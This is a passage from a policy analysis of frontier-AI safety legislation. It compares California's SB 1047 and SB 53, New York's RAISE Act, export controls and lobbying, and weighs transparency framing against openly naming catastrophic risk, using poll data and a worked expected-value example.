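Export controls limit some frontier development, but only by America's rivals. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such centers overseas to reach Nvidia chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That delay might give governments more time to prepare. But the controls don't require anyone to test a model or report an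 incident, and they leave American developers free to train models of any size. They also don't affect Chinese models that anyone can already download. The controls could reduce catastrophic risk if American companies use their lead to be more careful, but the label gives those companies a reason to keep racing.

### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Score | Evidence for | Evidence against |
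|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument follows label | Supported | SB 53's disclosure duties; Idaho's HB 118; local rules on data centers | Biden's order used a defence law but covered loss of control |
| Unjustified parts go first | Contradicted | California dropped the release ban while a committee still wanted audits | New York dropped audits and kept the release ban |
| Venue's mission prevails | Undecided for AI | Biodefence officials bought mainly for anthrax and smallpox | Little enforcement of AI laws to judge by |
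| Label's opponents oppose the measure | Undecided | Free speech groups objected to the White House's child-safety bargain | Business groups opposed both California bills |
| Burst enacts existing drafts | Supported for laws | The EU added rules for general-purpose models to a bill from 2021 | The September 2026 surge produced a new accord while drafted bills waited |
| Constituency determines durability | Supported, on thin evidence | CAISI had industry support and survived; Biden's reporting duties had little and ended | The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act survived without strong supporters |

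The failed prediction was right that neither state would end up with a release ban. But it was wrong about the order in New York, and wrong that audits would survive in either state. Audits are a natural part of a transparency law because they show the public whether a company's published claims are true.

There is little evidence on opponents because few groups oppose transparency. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, and only business and technology associations against it. One supporter was the iron workers' district council. Its members can earn money building data centers, so they might have opposed a construction ban for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The White House bargain is not a clear test either, because it contained no catastrophic-risk measure for the free speech groups to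 oppose.

The prediction about bursts should cover only legislatures, because heads of government acted in both AI surges without a finished bill. Legislators have relied much more on existing text, including outside surges. New York adopted most of California's law, and the federal draft of June 2026 also borrowed from it.

Evidence on how these laws are implemented may come soon. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, and California must start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents that year. If New York's office spends most of its time on ownership filings and little on dangerous AI capabilities, that will support the prediction about venues.

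### Lobbying, party control and better models

Industry lobbying explains some of the record better than labels do. The Los Angeles Times reported that Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Andrews reported that the changes to New York's bill followed pressure from the technology industry (*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The two explanations predict different outcomes for provisions that fit the label but cost developers money, and for provisions that don't fit the label and cost developers nothing.

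| Provision in SB 1047 | Suits transparency? | Costly for developers? | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Annual audits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release ban | No | Potentially | No |
| CalCompute | No | No | Yes |

CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, has little to do with transparency, but it was in both bills and required nothing of the large developers. The burden on developers correctly predicts all four results, while the transparency label predicts only two. Publishing safety plans was a small burden because the largest developers had already promised to do it, and SB 53's sponsors described its requirements as minimal compared with the companies' voluntary practice.

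Four provisions are too few to show which explanation is right, and New York's computing reports fit neither well. The reports were a transparency measure and would have cost little to write, but legislators dropped them anyway, perhaps because developers regarded the figures as a commercial secret. Lobbying and labels can also reinforce each other. A company that wants to avoid audits can more easily argue for "light-touch" rules once the sponsor has described the bill that way.

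Party control explains why President Trump revoked Biden's order, but it cannot explain the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53, because Democrats held California's governorship and legislature throughout. Democrats also controlled both in New York while the RAISE Act was narrowed. National politics may have indirectly influenced the New York law. Trump had just issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and funding restrictions over AI laws his administration considered excessive. Hochul could have expected a law that matched California's to be easier to defend, although she presented her signature as a challenge to the federal government.

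Changes in AI itself are harder to rule out as an explanation. Models became more capable between 2024 and 2025, and California's experts reported growing evidence of severe risks. That may have helped Newsom decide to sign a bill, but it does not explain why he signed a weaker one, since greater danger would normally be a reason for stronger rules. Changes in AI explain the events of 2026 much better, and no change of label seems to have been necessary for them. Trahan joined the federal negotiations because of Mythos's hacking abilities. After a series of incidents, she introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let an official suspend a dangerous model.

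### The case for other labels

The best argument for promoting safety measures under other labels is that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. SB 53 requires California's large frontier developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It also gives employees who assess the risks special protection against retaliation if they warn the authorities. A developer that ignores its own plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small for such a company but more than it would owe for breaking a voluntary promise.

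The milder label also attracted wide support. California's Senate passed an early version, without the main disclosure duties, 37 to 0 in May 2025. The Assembly passed the bill with those duties 45 to 7 in September. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York legislators and the sponsors of the federal draft used it as one.

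California's record does not prove that the label made the difference, because Newsom's experts, the duties and the argument for the bill all changed at the same time. Advocates can see the appeal of accepting a partial law without knowing which change mattered, but they need to ask whether it would help or hinder a fuller one later.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an open appeal to catastrophe has a 10% chance of producing a full law now. A transparency bill has a 60% chance of producing a law worth a quarter as much. If nothing passes, the next surge of attention has a 30% chance of producing the full law. Let r be that chance if a partial law is already in force. With the full law worth 1, the expected values are:

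Open appeal: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

Transparency bill: 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.75r) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.27 + 0.45r

The transparency bill is the better choice if r is above about 22%. A partial law could therefore be better even if it made legislators somewhat complacent and lowered the chance of a full law from 30% to 25%.

### The case for naming catastrophic risk openly

The calculation assumes that a failed open appeal has no lasting effect. People who favour frankness think that even a failed appeal changes what officials believe and so improves the chances next time. If an unsuccessful open campaign raised the chance of a full law in the next surge from 30% to 40%, the open appeal would be worth 0.46. The transparency bill would then be better only if r were above 42%, which means the partial law would have to make a full one considerably more likely.

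*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, partly because advocates avoid the subject. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". Searching for single words misses submissions that describe the same danger in other terms, but the gap is very large.

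The essay also describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own letter. The essay's author, who has an interest in persuading funders to support advocacy, accepts that a first meeting with an official may not be the place for complete bluntness. But if every organisation holds back every time, officials will reasonably conclude that even the specialists are not very worried.

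Public opinion gives advocates less reason for caution than it once seemed to. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

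These polls seem to conflict with the message test in *From catastrophic to concrete*, where existential risk scored lowest overall. But the test took place in October 2025, before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Participants also saw four messages at a time and picked those most and least likely to make them act, so a message could come last even if it worried them. Likewise, in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom thought of political action as the answer. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters, which suggests that people respond to some catastrophes more than others. Polls have a weakness too, since it takes no effort to tell an interviewer that you are concerned.

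Events in 2026 also support speaking frankly about AI risk. Coxon's open warning of extinction set off the September surge, in which members of both parties revived strong bills. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023.

The catastrophic-risk measures that are hard to justify under other labels have so far depended on naming catastrophe openly. SB 1047, the June version of the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline all did this, and each would have kept a dangerous model off the market or let someone stop it. None has become law in that form. When federal officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, they had to use export controls.
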